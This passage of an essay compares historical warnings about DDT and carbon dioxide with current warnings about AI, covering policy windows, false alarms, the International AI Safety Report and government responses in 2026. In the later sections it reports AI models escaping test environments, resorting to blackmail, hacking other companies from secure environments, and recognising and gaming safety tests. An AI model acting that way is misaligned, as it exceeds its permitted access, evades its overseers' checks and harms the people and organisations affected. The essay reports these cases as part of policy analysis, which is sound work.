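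This is a reason to give substitutes more weight than the debate over the 1965 report usually does. It is far from proof, because it rests on six hand-picked decisions and assumes that governments follow one fixed rule. It also does not clear industry of responsibility. DuPont stopped resisting limits when it expected to sell the replacement, so a substitute may work partly by turning an opponent into a supporter. Lacking a perfect substitute can also delay a limit without preventing it. Farmers who gave up dieldrin sheep dips would have to dip two or three times a year instead of once, and Soames gave them one extra season to prepare.

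### Attention cycles and policy windows

In a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that many public problems go through. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then some event brings the problem to everyone's attention, and people are confident that it can be solved. Next they realise what a solution would cost, often to themselves. Interest declines, and in the long final stage the problem gets only occasional attention. Downs added that laws and agencies created at the peak of interest usually outlast it.

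That last observation fits pesticides. Congress passed the 1964 pesticide law while *Silent Spring* was still fresh in people's minds, and environmental groups used one of its clauses in court six years later. Carbon dioxide stayed in the first stage, when mainly experts are concerned, throughout the 1960s, so Congress passed no such law on it. Downs's cycle describes this difference but does not explain why pesticides reached the second stage and carbon dioxide did not.

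John Kingdon, a political scientist, paid more attention to the proposals themselves in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes urgent or the political mood changes, and somebody must have a workable proposal ready before it closes. Abolishing protest registration was such a proposal in 1963, since it was easy to explain and took only a short bill. In the autumn of 1965, Congress had just passed laws on water quality and car exhaust, so the window for pollution policy was arguably open, but nobody had a carbon dioxide proposal ready.

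This makes the missing request more important than the table above does. If Revelle's subpanel had asked for a small carbon tax, for example, a later crisis might have revived the idea. Kingdon's theory is hard to test, though, because it is tempting to conclude that a window was open just because a law passed. A fair test would have to judge the political mood before looking at the result.

Gunter, who draws on this literature, adds that officials can use a controversy to advance their agencies' aims. The health and interior departments could gain influence over pesticides at the Department of Agriculture's expense. In 1965 no agency had power over carbon dioxide, so none could gain influence over it at another's expense.

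### Warnings that people remember

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which includes chapters on tobacco, DDT and climate change. It followed a 2001 volume of 14 case studies of hazards that governments had been slow to control. These histories can show how delay happens but not how often a warning deserves action, because the editors chose cases in which they already knew the hazard was real.

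This is hindsight selection, because people commemorate and study warnings that come true but usually forget mistaken ones, such as the 1971 calculation that particles in the air might start an ice age. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that each case in the 2001 volume had to be judged by the spirit of its own time. This is a sensible rule for judging decisions, but it doesn't correct the bias in how the cases were chosen.

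Early warnings look less reliable in a less selective sample. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher had listed them in the 1970s, before many were settled. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings (58 percent) proved valid and 13 did not. If later writers remembered 15 of the valid warnings and only 3 of the others, 83 percent of the warnings they discussed would have been right.

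Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished valid warnings from false alarms at the time. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions, and less often in the middle of other health scares. The amount of press coverage made no difference. *Silent Spring* looked doubtful by these signs, since Carson was writing as a citizen and the public had just been through scares over cranberries and thalidomide. The carbon dioxide appendix looked much sounder. But Mazur's sample consists of public controversies, so it is unlikely to include warnings that caused none, like the 1965 report.

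The European agency's editors had looked for false alarms for the 2001 volume and invited industry to suggest some, but found no suitable example. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected.

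The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on which cases are counted. Hansen and Tickner classified 4 of the 88 cases as false alarms, 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. Among the 32 cases settled as either real risks or false alarms, the false alarms made up 12.5 percent. Another 11 were alarms on which no government had acted. If all of those were unfounded, the share would rise to 15 of 43, or 35 percent, not far from the 42 percent in Mazur's sample. The 88 cases are also a list of complaints about regulation rather than a sample of warnings, so they give some idea of how often such complaints are justified but do not measure how often warnings are wrong.

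Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to the classification itself, which first appeared in a journal that year. Cox argues that it labels many uncertain risks as real without demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is too strong for this evidence, although they do show that many supposed false alarms, including global warming, ozone loss and second-hand smoke, were not false alarms.

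Swine flu is the most instructive of the four cases because an advisory committee persuaded a president to act within weeks. After an outbreak at an army camp in early 1976, most members of the committee on immunisation wanted to vaccinate the whole population. President Gerald Ford agreed and committed $135 million. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some of them died or fell ill from side effects, and the epidemic never came. One committee member had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The committee never properly discussed this, although the main objection, that distribution would take too long, was serious. The case shows that a committee with no power to give orders can be very influential when its advice is specific, the danger seems close and the remedy is fairly cheap.

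Historians also judge 1965 with hindsight. They know how much the Earth has warmed since, so they ask why the government failed to act. If the warming had been negligible, the same response would look prudent, and few people would have heard of the appendix.

### Records that could decide between the explanations

More cases can narrow the possible explanations, but only documents can show why particular officials acted as they did. Sheail (2013), in *Pesticides and the British environment*, used surviving Ministry of Agriculture files to add to the evidence on British pesticide policy from the archives of conservation bodies. Four kinds of American record would add similar evidence on carbon dioxide.

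- **Drafts of the 1965 appendix and notes of the subpanel's meetings.** If an early draft recommended using less fuel and a later one did not, the reason for the cut would matter a great deal. A member's wish for consensus would point to a fault of advisory committees, and a complaint from a department or company would point to obstruction.
- **The departments' replies to President Johnson about the 1965 recommendations.** An official who examined the forecast and found it too uncertain would support the case for waiting. A reply that ignored carbon dioxide, or called it some other department's business, would support the view that the channel was weak.
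- **Budget Bureau files on research.** Waiting for evidence is a good defence only if the government was trying to get it. Requests for carbon dioxide research that the bureau turned down, and its reasons, would show how hard it tried.
- **Letters between fuel companies and officials from 1965 to 1979.** A request to keep carbon dioxide out of a bill or a budget would change the case against industry for those years. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since much lobbying takes place by telephone or over lunch.

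The most useful evidence would be a written proposal from the late 1960s to tax or limit fossil fuels because of the climate, with an official's reasons for rejecting it. If a thorough search found no such proposal, the explanation would have to begin with why nobody made one.

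## How far the two cases bear on warnings about AI

Most writers who compare AI with DDT or carbon dioxide do so to argue that governments are once again reacting too slowly. In *The Insidious Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Munteanu, an ecologist and novelist, compares AI with pesticides, recalling Carson's point that DDT killed insects very well but did not stay where people sprayed it. A technology can therefore do its job and still cause harm elsewhere. This is also true of cars and antibiotics, so the point gives little idea of how dangerous AI is. A 2026 opinion article, *Are we approaching the ‘Silent Spring’ of artificial intelligence?*, uses more specific evidence, including AI models that broke out of test environments or resorted to blackmail.

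Other writers prefer the comparison with climate change. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) contrasts forty years of climate policy, including the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, with how little anyone has done about AI. But climate change is the older problem, and there was no international scientific panel on it until 1988, 23 years after the 1965 report. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that both problems lack political will more than technical solutions. That is doubtful for carbon dioxide in 1965, when little could replace coal and oil. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, offers five lessons to people working on AI safety, who may have less time to apply them than climate campaigners had.

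These writers all chose warnings they already knew were right, so their comparisons cannot show that the warnings about AI are right.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies act radically differently from the cigarette industry, because they publicise possible future dangers themselves. American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer unfavourable science by asking for more research. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares AI researchers with the physicists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb. This comparison fits better than either PSAC report in one respect, because many of the people warning about AI are also building it.

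### The International AI Safety Report

The closest current counterpart to the two PSAC reports is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, and focuses on risks from the most capable ones.

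Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already described the same dilemma. Neither PSAC report weighed the two risks so evenly. The pesticide panel wanted officials to act on "reasonable doubt", while Revelle's subpanel asked for more measurements.

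The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, whereas the carbon dioxide appendix at least recommended research. The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support the same report, but it also gives them no specific proposal to accept or reject.

The report also has no single intended reader, whereas the earlier two were written for Kennedy and Johnson. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United Kingdom, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, did not, though American researchers helped write the report.

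### What governments have done

The United States has relied mainly on AI companies' cooperation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

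The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each company must also announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

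Voluntary limits can work, as Britain's limits on pesticides did for some birds of prey. But the British scheme specified which uses of which chemicals had to stop, while the accord leaves each company to write its own standards.

The administration has also intervened more directly. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it told Anthropic to restrict access to two new models because they could carry out cyberattacks. It later asked OpenAI to preview another model only to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it. Kennedy and Johnson, by contrast, published both PSAC reports, so anyone could check the reasoning.

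The European Union has gone further in law. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio's report, had noted the date in advance. The Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

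On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that they begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that a new UN scientific panel gave every country the same evidence to work from. He also argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

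Governments have responded to AI much faster than they did to carbon dioxide. Less than three years after the Bletchley summit, one large market had binding rules. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly the danger is growing.

### The kind of evidence

The pesticide panel could point to dead birds, while Revelle's subpanel had precise measurements of carbon dioxide but had to infer most of its effects from theory. The evidence about AI is a mixture of the two. Bengio and colleagues find that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and fraud, though there is little systematic data on how often this happens. News also broke in the summer of 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies from supposedly secure environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hiscott and colleagues, members of Congress demanded urgent action.

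These break-ins are somewhat like the grebe deaths at Clear Lake. They show that a feared kind of harm can happen, but inferring a lasting loss of human control from them needs further argument, as did inferring chronic illness in people from the dead grebes.

Testing an AI model is also harder than testing a fat sample for DDT, because the model may behave differently during the test. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Developers have also been disclosing less to outsiders. In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that a transparency index in Stanford's annual AI review had fallen from 58 to 40.

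In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues more basically that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply the term to protein prediction, chess programs and face matching. This is a good objection to warnings about "AI" in general, but it is weaker against a report limited to general-purpose systems. The pesticide panel also faced hundreds of different products, and it dealt with them by identifying a property, persistence, that made some of them more dangerous.

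### How long before the harm

Pesticides were already killing wildlife in 1963, while the carbon dioxide forecast was for thirty-five years ahead. Some AI companies expect decisive changes much sooner than that. OpenAI's chief scientist has set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher, according to Axios, and an Anthropic co-founder expects a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself repeatedly. But Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

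A short timetable weakens the case for waiting. Fourteen years passed between the carbon dioxide appendix and the Charney report, and research at that pace would come too late for a danger three years away. Research on AI may move faster, because developers release new models every few months and researchers can test each one. But the results also go out of date sooner, and a reassuring result for one year's models may not apply to the next year's. According to the February report, AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

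Some mistakes with AI are easier to reverse than mistakes with DDT or carbon dioxide. A company can shut down a model within hours if the model runs on the company's own computers. A model released for anyone to download is the closest counterpart to a persistent pesticide, because the company cannot recall the copies that survive elsewhere.

### Warnings from the companies

Carson and most of PSAC's panel members did not sell the products they warned about, whereas several of the most prominent warnings about AI come from AI companies or their former staff. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged the world to take AI's risks as seriously as the climate crisis, though he said that none of the usual regulatory analogies applied directly (Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*).

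A warning about a product is hard to interpret when it comes from the seller. Axios reported in September 2026 that critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when a company warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed up development. But the companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, so they may know something that outsiders do not. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. The six-week delay is a small sacrifice, but the proposal to Congress is more specific than anything in the carbon dioxide appendix.

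Kayser-Bril's contrast between AI companies and older industries is weaker for oil than for tobacco. In 1965 Frank Ikard relayed the carbon dioxide forecast to oil executives without disputing it, and the industry began its organised campaign against climate policy only when limits seemed likely. AI companies' willingness to discuss danger may likewise depend on how much a proposed rule would cost them.

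Warnings about AI already get far more public attention than the carbon dioxide warning did. A 2026 warning by Jacob Coxon drew more than 100 million views within days, Fortune (2026) reports, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Views do not measure agreement, but officials could hardly miss a warning that spread so widely.

### Who pays, and whether one country can act

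The cost of a limit on new models would fall first on a few developers, much as the cost of banning DDT fell mainly on its makers. These developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, so they have a great deal to lose. At least 700 million people also used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and many would object to losing them.

A delay, however, could let people keep those systems while they waited longer for better ones. They would lose whatever medical or scientific benefits the newer models would have brought in the meantime. For most users, that would be much easier to accept than a large cut in fuel would have been in 1965, because existing models can partly substitute for new ones.

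A country's ability to act alone on AI also falls between the two earlier cases. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, so the United States could slow much of the most advanced work by itself. But Yashwant Singh argues that every major power is a possible source of AI risk and that none wants to slow down unilaterally. A country that slowed its AI companies might lose its lead to a rival, whereas one that burned less coal would reduce the world's emissions at least a little, whatever others did. The European Union has a different kind of power, because it can set conditions for any model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based.

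### The sceptics' case

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them made a fuller version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which groups AI with electricity and the internet.

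Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will easily overcome such obstacles. They say the heads of AI companies hold this belief and, more surprisingly, so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. For example, they criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They want a range of defences, with much more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm.

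If they are right, the comparison with carbon dioxide is misleading in one important way, because the gas warms the Earth whether or not institutions are ready, while most effects of AI depend on people adopting it. Their emphasis on resilience also recalls Thomas Schelling's view that societies could learn and adapt faster than the climate changed. But Schelling was counting on decades, and societies may have much less time to adapt to AI.

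Their view therefore depends partly on whether AI will soon automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models, which is necessary because one round of rejections cannot show how long the weakness will last.

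The break-ins of 2026 count against the argument that adoption sets the pace of AI's effects, because the agents got into other companies' systems without those companies having to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that stronger computer security is the kind of resilience they want. That answer is persuasive if defenders can improve their systems as quickly as developers improve the agents.
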